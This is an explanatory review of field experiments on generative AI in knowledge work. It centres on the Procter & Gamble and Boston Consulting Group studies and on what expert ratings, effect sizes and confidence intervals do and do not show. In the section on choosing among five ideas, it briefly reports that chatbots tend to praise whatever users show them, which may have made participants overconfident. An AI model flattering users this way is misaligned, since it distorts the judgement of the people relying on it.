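# Field experiments on generative AI in knowledge-work teams, and what expert ratings of their output measure

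## What these experiments compare, and why they rely on raters

Generative AI is software that produces text or images on request. The kind most relevant here runs on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever a user types. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made them famous. Since 2023, economists and management scholars have run field experiments to study how this software affects professional work. They randomly assign real workers to different conditions, usually with and without the AI, give them tasks like those in their jobs, and compare the results.

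Much professional work has no correct answer, so the researchers mostly hire raters, who score work they didn't produce. These scores are the main evidence that generative AI improves proposals, plans and reports, and on average they are higher when people use AI. It is harder to establish whether the work itself is better and whether anyone would pay more for it.

### A simple case: professionals writing alone

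*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports one of the earliest of these studies. Between 27 January and 21 February 2023, the researchers recruited 453 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers online. Each person did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes from their own occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the two tasks, the researchers told a randomly chosen half to register for ChatGPT, which then ran on the model GPT-3.5, and said they could use it on the second task. The other half, the control group, registered for an unrelated text editor so that both groups had the same inconvenience of signing up for a tool.

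The comparison depends on random assignment. People who choose to take up a new tool may be keener than their colleagues, or already better writers, and those differences could explain a gap in scores. Random assignment balances the groups on average, but chance differences can remain. Of the 13 background characteristics that Noy and Zhang checked, two differed noticeably between the groups (employment status and the share of human resources staff). Dropout can also distort the comparison. In this study, 11 percent of the treatment group left before the end, against 6 percent of the control group. If mostly weaker writers left the treatment group, the average score of those who remained would be too high. The results held when the researchers recalculated them under pessimistic assumptions about who had left.

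Experienced professionals from the same occupations scored the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing which group a text came from. Three of them read each text and were told to treat it as if they had received it at work. Writers were paid $10 and could earn up to $14 more for good grades. Raters could earn a bonus if their grades agreed with those of other raters.

The control group took 27 minutes on average to finish the second task. People with access to ChatGPT took about 11 minutes less, a reduction of about 40 percent. Their grades averaged 4.53, compared with 3.80 for the control group, and the paper reports an 18 percent gain in quality.

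### Treatment effects and standard deviations

The treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome caused by being in one condition rather than another. At its simplest it is a subtraction:

treatment effect = average score with AI − average score without AI

On the second task, the ChatGPT group scored 4.53 − 3.80 = 0.73 points higher than the control group. But it had already scored about 0.15 points higher on the first task, before being offered ChatGPT. So Noy and Zhang compared the groups by how much each person's grade changed between the two tasks. Subtracting the first-task gap from 0.73 gives a rough estimate of the effect, about 0.6 points.

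Is 0.6 points a lot? That depends on how widely grades vary. If nearly every text earns a 4, it is a big jump; if grades scatter from 1 to 7, it is a modest one. Researchers therefore often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores, a measure of how far a typical score lies from the average:

effect in SD units = treatment effect ÷ standard deviation of scores

Many studies express effects in standard deviations (SD) of the control group's outcomes, but Noy and Zhang used the SD of the grades people earned before the treatment. They report an effect of 0.45 SD in the body of their paper and 0.41 SD in a figure, where the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.59. If grades follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.41 SD lifts an average text above about two thirds of the texts written without the tool.

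Comparing effects in standard deviations (SD) across studies requires knowing which standard deviation each study divided by. In Noy and Zhang's study, an effect of a little over 0.4 SD corresponded to an 18 percent rise in grades. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect of 0.37 SD in an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, but that was an increase of only 9.6 percent. The effect in SD also depends on whether a study averages its grades. Two raters of the same text in Noy and Zhang's study agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.44 (a measure of reliability), and averaging three such grades cancels some of their disagreement. By the usual formula, this shrinks the spread by about a fifth, so an effect of 0.41 SD on single grades would become about 0.52 SD on averaged grades of the same texts.

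The 0.41 SD is the effect of offering ChatGPT, averaged over everyone, including people who would have made the same choice about using it without the offer. On the second task, only 80 percent of the treatment group used ChatGPT, and between 10 and 20 percent of the control group did too. If the offer affected grades only by changing who used ChatGPT, dividing by the gap in use (60 to 70 percentage points) gives an effect of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 SD for people who would use it only if offered it.

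### What the control group leaves out

A control group of people without AI shows how much the AI adds to people's work. To measure how much people add to the AI's work, researchers also need scores for the AI's unaided output. Noy and Zhang mixed raw ChatGPT texts in with those the raters graded. Participants who had used ChatGPT scored no higher than the raw texts, so grades had gone up largely because raters were now grading ChatGPT's writing. A third of the treatment group reported submitting the first output unedited, and most of those who did edit were active for no more than two minutes after pasting it in.

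The same gap appears across the field. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read studies, and pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People working with generative AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 SD on average. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI did 0.35 SD worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The pool mixes very different tasks and outcomes, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a common scale does not make a gain in speed equivalent to a gain in creative quality for someone making a decision.

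### Why open-ended work needs raters

Some work can be checked against a clear standard, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. A proposal for a new toothbrush has no single correct answer to compare it with, and two very different proposals may both be good. Sales would be the natural measure, but most early proposals never become products, and any sales come years later.

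That leaves human judgement and measures that software can compute from the text, such as its length. RAND, an American research institute, describes the same problem in testing language models on open-ended tasks, where researchers often have to choose between naive automatic metrics and costly human grading. Raters can at least assess a proposal as a whole, and they can do so within weeks. Some researchers now use a model grader, a language model that scores the output alongside or instead of human raters.

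Cost affects the choice of tasks as well as the scoring. Noy and Zhang chose tasks that did not demand precise factual accuracy, partly because exhaustively checking the claims in an open-ended research task would have exceeded their budget for raters. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the experimental literature and found that over 70 percent of studies used simple, well-defined tasks. Much professional work has vaguer goals and requires more knowledge of the particular company, and there is less evidence about such work.

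### From a finished proposal to market value

Between a finished proposal and any income stands a series of decisions. Someone rates the proposal. Managers select it from among its rivals, a team develops it, the company launches it, and customers buy the product or leave it on the shelf. Written as a sum:

expected value = chance of selection × chance of development once selected × chance of launch once developed × expected profit once launched

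Most of the experiments measure nothing beyond the rating, which is not one of the terms in the sum. The rating matters only to the extent that it correlates with those terms.

In a hypothetical company, a proposal has a 10 percent chance of selection, then a 50 percent chance of development and a 50 percent chance of launch, and a launched product earns an average profit of $10 million. The proposal is therefore worth $250,000. If AI makes proposals more convincing, so that the chance of selection rises to 12 percent and nothing else changes, the value rises to $300,000. If the resulting products also appeal less to customers and the average profit falls to $8 million, the value falls to $240,000, but raters would record an improvement either way.

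Selection raises a further difficulty because proposals compete for a limited number of places. A company that can afford to develop five proposals a year will develop five even if all the scores rise. If AI raises every score by the same amount, the company will choose the same proposals and gain only if they are actually better than they would have been without AI.

At Procter & Gamble, the researchers could not observe development or commercialization. They argue that even a modest rise in the chance of advancing a high-impact product could bring hundreds of millions of dollars in expected revenue. That may well be true, given the company's size, but the experiment did not measure any of these later outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly caution that the pooled estimates from their 420 papers do not establish how collaboration with AI affects the performance of organizations. A rating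 used in place of later sales is a surrogate outcome, and researchers have to test separately whether it is a valid substitute.

Discussions of these experiments often conflate three separate questions: whether the score rose, whether the work improved, and whether the work would earn more.

Random assignment and blinded raters can settle whether the score rose, and in Noy and Zhang's study it plainly did.

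Whether a higher score means better work depends on the score's validity, which is how closely it tracks the quality it is supposed to measure. Validity seems fairly safe to assume for a delicate email, because an email that an experienced colleague finds clear and tactful has mostly served its purpose. It is less safe to assume for a short report. GPT-3.5 was not a reliable source of facts, and nobody systematically checked the facts in the reports, so a report with an invented figure could have earned a high grade.

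Earnings depend on buyers and competitors, whom the raters do not represent. Noy and Zhang point out that a piece of writing used to show that a company had put human effort into it, which readers may have valued. Once readers know that software can produce the same text in seconds, demand for such writing could fall even as its grades rise. The closest evidence of value other than the grades comes from the participants. Two months later, 42 percent of the former treatment group had used ChatGPT in their job in the past week, against 27 percent of the control group. This suggests that they found it useful, but there is no comparable evidence from their customers.

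### Which AI the results describe

Every effect size in this literature was measured with a particular model, and a paper's publication date doesn't reliably show which one. According to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), from Harvard's D3 Institute, a well-known experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group first circulated in September 2023 but appeared in a journal only in March 2026. The consultants had GPT-4. The Procter & Gamble study appeared in a journal in June 2026, but its workshops took place between May and July 2024, with GPT-4 and, in July, GPT-4o. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists more than twenty later releases, up to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon in October. These systems are far stronger than those the participants had.

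*The Cybernetic Teammate* presents its effect sizes as an indication of direction, not as precise estimates for future models. Adjusting the old numbers upward by a rule of thumb would be a mistake, because although a stronger model should write better proposals, scores cannot exceed the top of the scale, and a control group that has never used the software is much harder to find than it was in early 2023. The averages also don't show a simple trend. An earlier meta-analysis by the same team as *AutoAnalysis*, mostly of older, non-generative AI, found a gain of 0.64 SD over people alone, slightly more than the 0.53 for generative AI, but the tasks and participants had changed along with the technology.

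The measurement problems still mostly apply. A rater who has no time to check a figure will miss a false one whichever model produced it, and a grade given in the week of the experiment does not measure later sales.

### What makes a study a team study

Noy and Zhang's participants worked alone, and so did the consultants. Much of the research on "human-AI collaboration" also pairs one person with one program. *The Cybernetic Teammate* adopts a definition of a team as two or more people who depend on each other to some extent and share responsibility for the tasks and the joint output. Under this definition, colleagues who work in the same office but each write their own report are not a team.

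In a team study, the members submit one piece of work together, and the raters' score applies to the whole team. Researchers therefore have to analyze the results by team, so they need more participants to get the same number of observations. At Procter & Gamble, 791 professionals, some working alone and some in pairs, produced 550 proposals to score. Comparing a pair with AI to a person without it also raises a problem. The pair has both a colleague and AI, and researchers can't separate the effects of the two with a single control group.

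## Assigning people, teams and AI at random: the Procter and Gamble experiment

The experiment at Procter & Gamble (P&G) randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. This two-by-two design shows what AI adds for individuals and for pairs, and what a colleague adds with and without AI.

### The workshop

Between May and July 2024, the researchers ran one-day online workshops for P&G staff in research and development (R&D) and commercial roles. They had spent about a year planning with the company's leadership, and they copied its usual first step in developing a product, in which very small teams of R&D and commercial staff come up with ideas. Participants worked on problems that their own business units (baby care, feminine care, grooming or oral care) were then trying to solve. One problem was how to persuade consumers to try a form of product they had never used,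 and another was how to change people's doses of a health product.

The researchers excluded 35 of the 826 participants because they had not been randomly assigned to a condition. Latecomers had all worked alone without AI, and the most senior staff had all worked alone with it. That left 791 people, though some accounts give 776, the number who also completed the surveys. The researchers randomized separately within each business unit and region (Europe or the Americas). 154 people worked alone without AI, 155 worked alone with it, 115 pairs worked without AI and 126 pairs worked with it. Each pair had one commercial and one R&D member, matched at random. They talked over Microsoft Teams, and one randomly chosen member shared a screen and submitted the proposal.

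Before the task, one of the researchers gave the AI groups an hour of training with their GPT-4 chatbot and a set of recommended prompts, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the tool and the training. Only 38 percent used the recommended prompts, and they did no better than the rest. According to the April 2025 working-paper version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, the control groups received the same training after submitting their proposals and then repeated the task with AI. The main results use only the first round.

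Participants had signed up partly to learn about generative AI, so people who first had to work without it might have felt unfairly treated and made less effort. To prevent this, the researchers told everyone that they would get a personalized version of the workshop, without mentioning the other conditions. They also promised to present the best proposals to business unit leaders and chose the winners separately within each condition, so that nobody without AI competed against people who had it. Raters who did not know the conditions then scored all 550 proposals from 1 to 10.

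### When a partner did not appear

If one member of a planned pair failed to turn up, the researchers moved the other to an individual condition. This preserved data, but it meant that assignment to working alone was not entirely random. The bias is probably limited, because the move depended on the partner's absence, not the person's own behaviour. But each pair combined one person from R&D with one from the commercial side, so if commercial staff missed more workshops, more R&D staff would end up working alone.

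About 60 percent of the people working alone came from R&D, compared with exactly half of those in pairs. Those working alone had also been at P&G longer, about 12 years on average against 10. Among both individuals and pairs, people with and without AI were similar on the characteristics that the paper lists. Comparisons between AI and no AI are therefore safer than comparisons between individuals and pairs. When the researchers adjusted for seniority, years at the company, gender and earlier use of AI, the advantage of pairs over individuals (both without AI) rose from 0.24 to 0.31 SD, so differences in these characteristics probably did not create it. Researchers planning a similar study could avoid most of the problem by randomly assigning pairs and conditions only after everyone has logged in.

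### What AI added for individuals and for pairs

The table gives average quality scores relative to individuals without AI, in SD of that group's scores.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In a pair | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Gain from a colleague | 0.24 | 0.02 | |

*The Cybernetic Teammate* mostly compares the other three groups with individuals who had no AI, and all three did significantly better. But companies that already use pairs for this work, as P&G does, need to know what AI adds to a pair. Pairs with AI scored an estimated 0.15 SD higher than pairs without it (p = 0.24). If AI made no difference to pairs, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. The paper's standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.40 SD, so AI may have done nothing for the pairs or helped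 them as much as it helped individuals.

The experiment was too small to show whether AI helps individuals more than it helps pairs. The gain was statistically significant only for individuals, but the two gains differ by a little over 0.2 SD, and the same standard errors give an interval for this difference from about −0.10 to 0.55. The experiment does show that offering these employees AI and an hour of training raised their scores, by an average of about 0.26 SD across both settings, with an interval from roughly 0.10 to 0.42.

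Participants with AI also worked faster. In the working paper, individuals with AI spent 16.4 percent less time on the task than individuals without it, and pairs with AI spent 12.7 percent less. Judging by the paper's figures, the task was short even without AI, typically taking someone working alone around 25 minutes.

### "Matched" does not mean "equal"

According to the abstract, individuals with AI "matched the performance of teams without AI". Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in a blog post that these individuals "performed just as well". A fellow of the Harvard institute that led the study used the heading "When teaming with AI equals teaming with humans" in a commentary for Fortune (2025).

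Individuals with AI scored about 0.13 SD higher than pairs without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. A study can fail to detect a difference because there is none or because it has too few participants. To show that two groups are equal for practical purposes, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, say 0.1 SD in either direction, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within those limits.

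Individuals with AI were probably not much worse than pairs without it, and they may have been considerably better. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.09 to 0.35 SD, so the experiment does not show that the two were equal. A manager who wants to know whether one person with AI could replace a pair at this stage mostly cares about the lower end of the interval, which is close to zero.

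For a company that pays by the hour, comparing one proposal with one proposal also favors the pairs, because it leaves out labor. A pair uses two people's time to produce one proposal, whereas the same two people working separately with AI would produce two. If the scores follow a bell curve, the better of those two would score on average about 0.85 SD above the control group, compared with 0.39 for a pair's single proposal. The real advantage of working separately would be smaller, because a high score is partly luck with the raters and the company would have to recognize the better proposal.

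### Does AI replace the colleague?

The researchers use the four averages to estimate why AI helps. They reason that because pairs already have a colleague, AI can improve a pair's work only by doing things a colleague doesn't. The gain for pairs (0.15) is about 40 percent of the gain for individuals (0.37), so they attribute roughly 40 percent of the individual gain to help with parts of the work that do not involve collaboration. They attribute the remaining 60 percent to AI doing what a colleague would otherwise have done. They describe the split as indicative and not causal.

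Even the 40 percent is uncertain. The gain for pairs could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.10 and 0.40 SD, which would put the figure anywhere from below zero to more than 100 percent. Even if the averages were exact, pairs could have gained less for reasons other than AI taking over a colleague's role. Two people sharing one screen may use a chatbot less well than one person typing alone, since agreeing on what to ask takes effort. A good proposal may also be harder to improve than a mediocre one, whether the help comes from a person or from AI. The researchers transcribed the pairs' conversations, and comparing what colleagues contributed with and without AI would be a more direct test.

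### The best proposals

A company that develops only a few ideas cares more about its best proposals than about the average. The researchers therefore counted how many proposals from each group had quality scores in the top tenth of all 550. The percentages they report correspond to these numbers:

| | Proposals in the top tenth | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without AI | 9 of 154 | 5.8% |
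| Individuals with AI | 12 of 155 | 7.7% |
| Pairs without AI | 11 of 115 | 9.6% |
| Pairs with AI | 19 of 126 | 15.1% |

The paper describes pairs with AI as roughly three times as likely as individuals without it to produce a top proposal. The ratio is closer to 2.6, and the difference is statistically significant. Pairs with AI did not differ significantly from pairs without it (p = 0.19), and their difference from individuals with AI was borderline (p = 0.06). The researchers had also not made top proposals a main focus in the plan they registered before collecting data. That AI and a colleague together are especially good at producing exceptional work is a promising hypothesis for another experiment, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of proposals.

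Individuals with AI had a much higher average score than individuals without it, but produced only slightly more top proposals. If AI had raised every score by 0.37 SD, about 11 or 12 percent of their proposals should have reached the top tenth, but only 7.7 percent did. The published standard errors imply that scores varied about 15 percent less among individuals with AI than among those without, which may explain the shortfall. Pairs with AI did not show this reduction in variation. For people working alone, AI seems to have done more to improve weak and middling proposals than to produce outstanding ones.

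### Five ideas, one choice

Participants wrote down five ideas, chose one, and developed it into a full proposal. The researchers had scores for both the ideas and the proposals, so they could see at which stage AI helped. Asking everyone for exactly five ideas removed one likely advantage of AI, since a chatbot can produce dozens in a minute.

AI raised the average quality of the five ideas but did not help people choose among them. Pairs without AI picked their highest-scoring idea about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for the two AI groups and 20 percent for choosing at random. The gap between pairs with and without AI is roughly twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

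To see what the worse choices cost, suppose that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. The best of five ideas will on average be 1.16 SD above the mean of the five, where the SD is now the spread of ideas and not of final scores. The other four will average 0.29 SD below the mean. If people who miss the best idea choose at random among the rest, then:

average benefit of choosing = chance of picking the best × 1.16 − chance of missing it × 0.29

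Choosing adds about 0.44 SD over the average idea when the chance of picking the best is 50 percent, and about 0.25 SD when the chance is 37 percent. AI therefore has to raise the average idea by about 0.19 SD to make up for the worse choices. It raised the average by more than that, because the chosen ideas in the AI groups still scored higher.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the worse choices. Chatbots tend to praise whatever users show them, which may have made people too confident in an idea they already liked. People may also think less carefully about ideas they did not come up with. The gap between each participant's best and worst ideas was about the same in every condition, so AI users' ideas do not seem to have been harder to tell apart. Pairs with AI chose no better than individuals with AI. A company could ask someone who had not worked on the ideas to choose among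 them, but the experiment did not test this.

The "best" idea here is the one the raters scored highest, and nobody knows which of the five ideas would have sold best. Participants had often worked at P&G for a decade, whereas the raters were business and engineering students or recent graduates, so an employee who chose the idea the raters ranked second may sometimes have been right. The 37 and 50 percent figures therefore measure how often participants agreed with the raters.

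### Technical and commercial ideas

The raters also placed each proposal on a seven-point scale from commercial to technical. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to write technical proposals and commercial staff tended to write commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared.

The results for pairs are less clear. The researchers write that pairs without AI produced more balanced proposals than individuals, but they report that these pairs' proposals clustered at the technical and commercial ends of the scale, probably because one member dominated. Their evidence for two clusters is a bimodality coefficient, a statistic that tends to be higher when a distribution has two peaks. It was 0.564 for pairs without AI and 0.482 for pairs with AI. A flat distribution has a coefficient of about 0.556, so 0.564 is weak evidence of two peaks.

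A balance between technical and commercial ideas may be valuable later, when a product has to be both possible to make and possible to sell. It does not explain the higher ratings, though, because quality scores did not vary significantly with how technical a proposal was. It may also have a drawback, since proposals written with AI resembled one another more closely.

### Experience with product development

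The researchers also divided participants by whether product development was a core part of their job. They emphasize that people outside product development who worked alone with AI scored about as high as pairs without AI that included at least one person from product development. They conclude that AI can substitute for the guidance of a more experienced colleague.

But the ratings show almost no gap in expertise for AI to close. Among people working alone without AI, those from product development scored 0.01 SD above the control group's average, and the others scored 0.01 SD below it. AI raised scores by 0.43 SD for people in product development and 0.32 SD for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups are small enough that a real gap of up to about 0.3 SD could have gone unnoticed, but there is no evidence here that AI helped less experienced people more.

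Surprisingly, people who develop products for a living did no better at a product development task. Experience may matter little when someone has half an hour to write up an early idea. Or it may matter in ways the raters could not see. An experienced developer may know that a certain package will jam the filling machine and avoid it without saying so, and a rater outside the company cannot give credit for that. If so, the scores do not measure part of what the company pays experienced staff for, with or without AI.

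Partners from product development may have helped more than others. Pairs with at least one member from product development scored 0.31 SD higher than individuals without AI, while pairs with none scored 0.02 SD higher. The second estimate has a standard error of 0.23, so it is weak evidence on whether a colleague from outside product development helps.

### Confidence, mood and copied text

People who used AI enjoyed the task more. Compared with individuals working without AI, individuals with AI reported a 0.46 SD greater rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement. The rise was 0.64 SD greater for pairs with AI and 0.27 SD greater for pairs without it. These are reactions to a single day with a fairly new tool, and the researchers warn against assuming they would last.

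Yet participants with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to be in the top tenth. The researchers see this as a disconnect between actual and perceived performance. A more charitable explanation is that the question asked people to rank themselves against others, and they didn't know that some participants had no AI. Someone who assumes everybody has the same tool may think their proposal is good and still not expect it to stand out.

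To measure how much AI text people submitted, the researchers counted the sentences in each proposal that were at least 90 percent similar to the AI's output. Many participants took more than three quarters of their proposal from the AI, while a noticeable minority used none of its text and apparently consulted it only to develop or check ideas. Participants who submitted any AI text had sent 18.7 prompts on average, and those whose whole proposal came from the AI had sent 23.9. The researchers take this as a sign that people were not simply copying and pasting.

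That seems right, but sending many prompts does not show that people improved the result. Someone who has the AI write every section will send more prompts than someone who asks for a few suggestions. None of the four conditions provides ratings of proposals that the AI wrote from the problem statement alone, which would be comparable to the raw ChatGPT texts in Noy and Zhang's study.

### Larger teams with one AI or several

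P&G's pairs shared one screen. An experiment described in a review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues bears on whether they would have done better with a chatbot each. In *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024) brought 435 professionals and students to a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing and randomly formed 122 teams of three to five. In one group, teams had no AI. In another, each team shared one ChatGPT account running GPT-4, and in the third, every member had their own. Each team wrote a series of articles about job hunting for students and a digital strategy for a retail chain. Six raters recruited online scored each piece from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition the team was in.

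Teams without AI averaged 5.59 for overall quality. Teams with a shared AI averaged 5.99, and teams with one AI each averaged 5.97. These gains are about 0.35 and 0.33 standard deviations (SD) of the scores among teams without AI. Both are more than twice the estimate for pairs at P&G, but they lie within the P&G interval of −0.10 to 0.40, so the two experiments do not conflict. Together, they make it more likely that AI helps teams as well as individuals. Li and colleagues counted each team's two pieces of work as separate observations, which may make their result look more certain than it is.

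Giving every member a chatbot made no detectable difference, but the confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.25 points, so a small benefit or a small harm remains possible. Li and colleagues also calculate that the data favor no effect by more than 1,300 to 1. That figure is a worse guide than the interval because it depends on default assumptions about how large the effect might be. If those assumptions allow for enormous effects, the data will strongly favor zero over almost any modest effect. Among the teams with several chatbots, those in which one or two members wrote most of the prompts did better, but nobody assigned teams to work that way. Teams with one skilled user may have both relied on that person and done well.

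Li and colleagues got a different result from the P&G study for people working alone with AI. At P&G, individuals with AI scored slightly higher than pairs without it. Li and colleagues later recruited 139 people to do their teams' tasks alone with ChatGPT, and these people averaged 5.22, about 0.3 SD below the teams without AI. The two studies used different tasks, and a team of three to five has more people to draw on than a pair. The P&G design is also much stronger on this question, because Li and colleagues did not randomly assign people to work alone or in a team. Their solo participants came from a separate, later sample, were rated in a separate round, and spent much less time on the tasks. After adjusting for time, the researchers no longer found a significant difference, and their abstract describes the individuals as having "matched" conventional teams. But people who choose to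 spend longer on a task may differ in other ways from those who rush it, so adjusting for time can't replace giving people a fixed amount of it.

The review misreports two of the original results. It says that AI improved team performance by "2-4 percentage points", but this figure is the share of the variation in scores that AI explained. An effect of 0.35 SD explains only about that much when individual teams vary a lot. The review also says that solo AI users scored "38 to 44% lower" than teams without AI, when the differences were 0.38 to 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, or about 7 to 8 percent. The original papers are a safer source of numbers for comparing studies like these.

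### Limits and ties to the company

The researchers acknowledge several limits. The pairs were mostly strangers who worked together online for one day, so the experiment provides little evidence about established teams that share an office, argue and revise their work over months. It covers one company, one early stage of product development and pairs with complementary skills. Because the participants had little experience of writing prompts and the chatbot was not designed for groups, the researchers suggest that the benefits they found may be a lower bound. That is plausible for the AI, but the control groups might also do better in other circumstances, since colleagues who know each other well may gain more from working together than strangers do.

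Four of the study's eleven authors worked for P&G and helped arrange access to its staff. P&G made gifts to the Harvard institute between 2023 and 2025, and Karim Lakhani, one of the lead researchers, was a paid consultant to the company in 2021 and 2022. The authors state that they kept full intellectual independence, and Mollick writes in his blog post, also titled *The Cybernetic Teammate*, that P&G had no control over the results or data.

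Random assignment, a plan registered in advance and raters who did not know the conditions make it hard for a sponsor to influence the main scores. The authors had more freedom in interpreting those scores, and all of them, including the four from P&G, helped revise the paper. The table of averages therefore deserves more weight than the claim that the software acted as a teammate.

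## Choosing the task and the yardstick: when good ratings accompany wrong answers

The P&G proposals had no correct answer, so the researchers had to rely on the raters' scores. A year earlier, several of the same researchers had run an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. Half the participants worked on an open-ended task and half on a business case with a correct answer, which let the researchers check whether the recommendations that raters liked were also right.

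### The consultants and the jagged frontier

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied 758 early-career consultants, about 7 percent of the firm's consultants at that level. Each worked alone. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the two tasks and to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, or GPT-4 with an overview of prompting (videos and documents on how to use the model well). Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. Honest effort counted toward the annual bonus, the bottom 5 percent lost that credit, and supervisors learned who had finished in the top fifth.

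BCG collected the data and passed them to the researchers, three of whom worked for the firm. According to the working paper of the same title (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), 852 consultants enrolled and 758 finished. The final groups were nearly equal in size, so dropout probably differed little between conditions.

The "jagged frontier" is the irregular boundary between what an AI model does well and what it does badly. Two tasks may seem equally hard to a consultant and still lie on opposite sides of it. The researchers chose one task on each side by testing drafts on GPT-4 until simple prompts produced good work on the product task and a wrong answer on the business case. The results therefore show that AI can help a lot and harm a lot within the same job, but not how often either happens. To estimate an average effect, a company would have to draw tasks at random from its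 workload.

### Eighteen questions about a shoe

The 385 consultants with the product task had 90 minutes to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. They answered 18 questions, which asked for things like ten product ideas, a breakdown of the market, a press release and a memo to inspire employees. Three MBA students scored each answer from 1 to 10 for creativity, analysis, writing or persuasiveness, depending on the question.

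| | No AI | AI | AI and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| SD of quality scores | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Questions answered | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last question | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |

The scores of the two groups with AI hardly overlapped with those of the control group. The paper's test statistics imply that a randomly chosen consultant with AI but no overview would outscore one without AI about 93 percent of the time.

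The gains are about 2.9 and 3.3 control-group standard deviations (SD), compared with 0.37 SD for individuals in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. Each BCG score averages up to 54 grades (18 questions with three raters each), which shrinks the SD, whereas each P&G score came from a single proposal. The larger figures therefore do not mean that AI helped consultants eight times as much.

The time limit may also explain part of the gain in quality, because consultants with AI worked faster. Consultants had 90 minutes for 18 questions, an average of five minutes each, and the last question asked for the outline of a 2,500-word article. The average consultant without AI reached it with about six minutes left, while those with AI had 25 to 29 minutes. Given a week for the same work, consultants without AI might have closed some of the gap.

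### How blank answers entered the average

The raters scored only the questions a consultant answered. Dell'Acqua and colleagues do not say whether they counted unanswered questions as zero or left them out of the average, but the published spreads make it almost certain which they did.

The final scores must leave out unanswered questions, unless consultants who skipped more questions earned higher grades on the rest that almost exactly offset the blanks. Consultants without AI answered 82 percent of the questions on average, with an SD of 17 percentage points. If blanks had counted as zero, their average score of 4.38 would mean that the questions they did answer earned about 4.38 ÷ 0.82 = 5.3. Differences in completion alone would then have produced an SD of about 0.17 × 5.3 = 0.9 points in the final scores, twice the 0.45 in the table.

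Leaving blanks out of the averages makes the main result more conservative in one respect, because the control group lost nothing for its missing work. If blanks had counted as zero, the gain from AI alone would have been roughly 1.6 points instead of 1.3. The groups' averages also cover somewhat different questions, but the researchers found consistent results when they analyzed each question separately, so the mix of questions can't explain the gain. Questions that many people in the control group did not reach are still a problem, because the only control answers came from the faster consultants. Researchers running a timed study should decide in advance how to treat blanks and report completion as a separate outcome.

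### Whether AI narrowed the gap between consultants

The study is well known for suggesting that AI helps weaker workers most. In the 2023 working paper, consultants in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 43 percent when they used AI on the second task, and those in the upper half improved by 17 percent. The 2026 version still suggests that AI may narrow performance gaps among elite professionals.

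The percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, which exaggerates the contrast between the lower and upper halves. Some consultants landed in the lower half because of a bad half hour or a harsh rater and would have improved the second time anyway. Some in the upper half had been lucky and would have slipped. A fairer test would compare AI users with control consultants from the same half. In the table, quality scores also varied more among consultants with AI than among those without it. AI may still have helped weaker consultants more, but it did not make the final scores more equal.

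### What footwear designers thought of the ideas

Because MBA students are not experts on shoes, the researchers hired five students of product or industrial design with experience in footwear. The researchers split the answers to the first question, which asked for at least ten ideas, into about 3,850 single ideas and put them in random order. Four of the design students scored each idea for creativity from 1 to 10. They were told to ignore grammar and spelling, and they did not know that AI had played any part.

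Ideas from the control group averaged 4.04. Ideas from consultants with AI scored 12 percent higher, and those from consultants who also had the overview scored 14 percent higher. In the main analysis, the corresponding gains were 30 and 34 percent. It would be natural to conclude that people who know the field are harder to impress, but the two ratings differ in at least four ways:

| | Main rating | Creativity rating |
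|---|---|---|
| Question | All 18 | Only the first |
| Criterion | Creativity, analysis, writing or persuasiveness | Creativity |
| Raters | MBA students | Design students with footwear experience |
| Unit | A whole answer | A single idea |

A second re-rating rules out one of these explanations, that knowing about footwear by itself makes raters less impressed by work done with AI. Three of the same design students later scored whole answers to all 18 questions, with two of them reading each answer. This time the gains were 36 and 39 percent, larger than those the MBA students had recorded.

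The remaining possible explanations are the question asked, the criterion used and the unit rated. AI may help less with inventing a shoe than with writing a press release about it. A whole answer can also earn credit for qualities that no single idea has, such as a clear layout or a good range of markets. To separate these explanations, the same raters would have to score the answers to the first question for creativity twice, once as complete lists and once idea by idea.

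The effect in SD also depends on whether the unit is a single grade or an averaged score. Single grades of single ideas had an SD of about 2 points, judging by the share of variation that the paper's model explains. The gains of 0.47 and 0.57 points are therefore about 0.23 and 0.28 SD, less than a tenth of the figures for the averaged scores.

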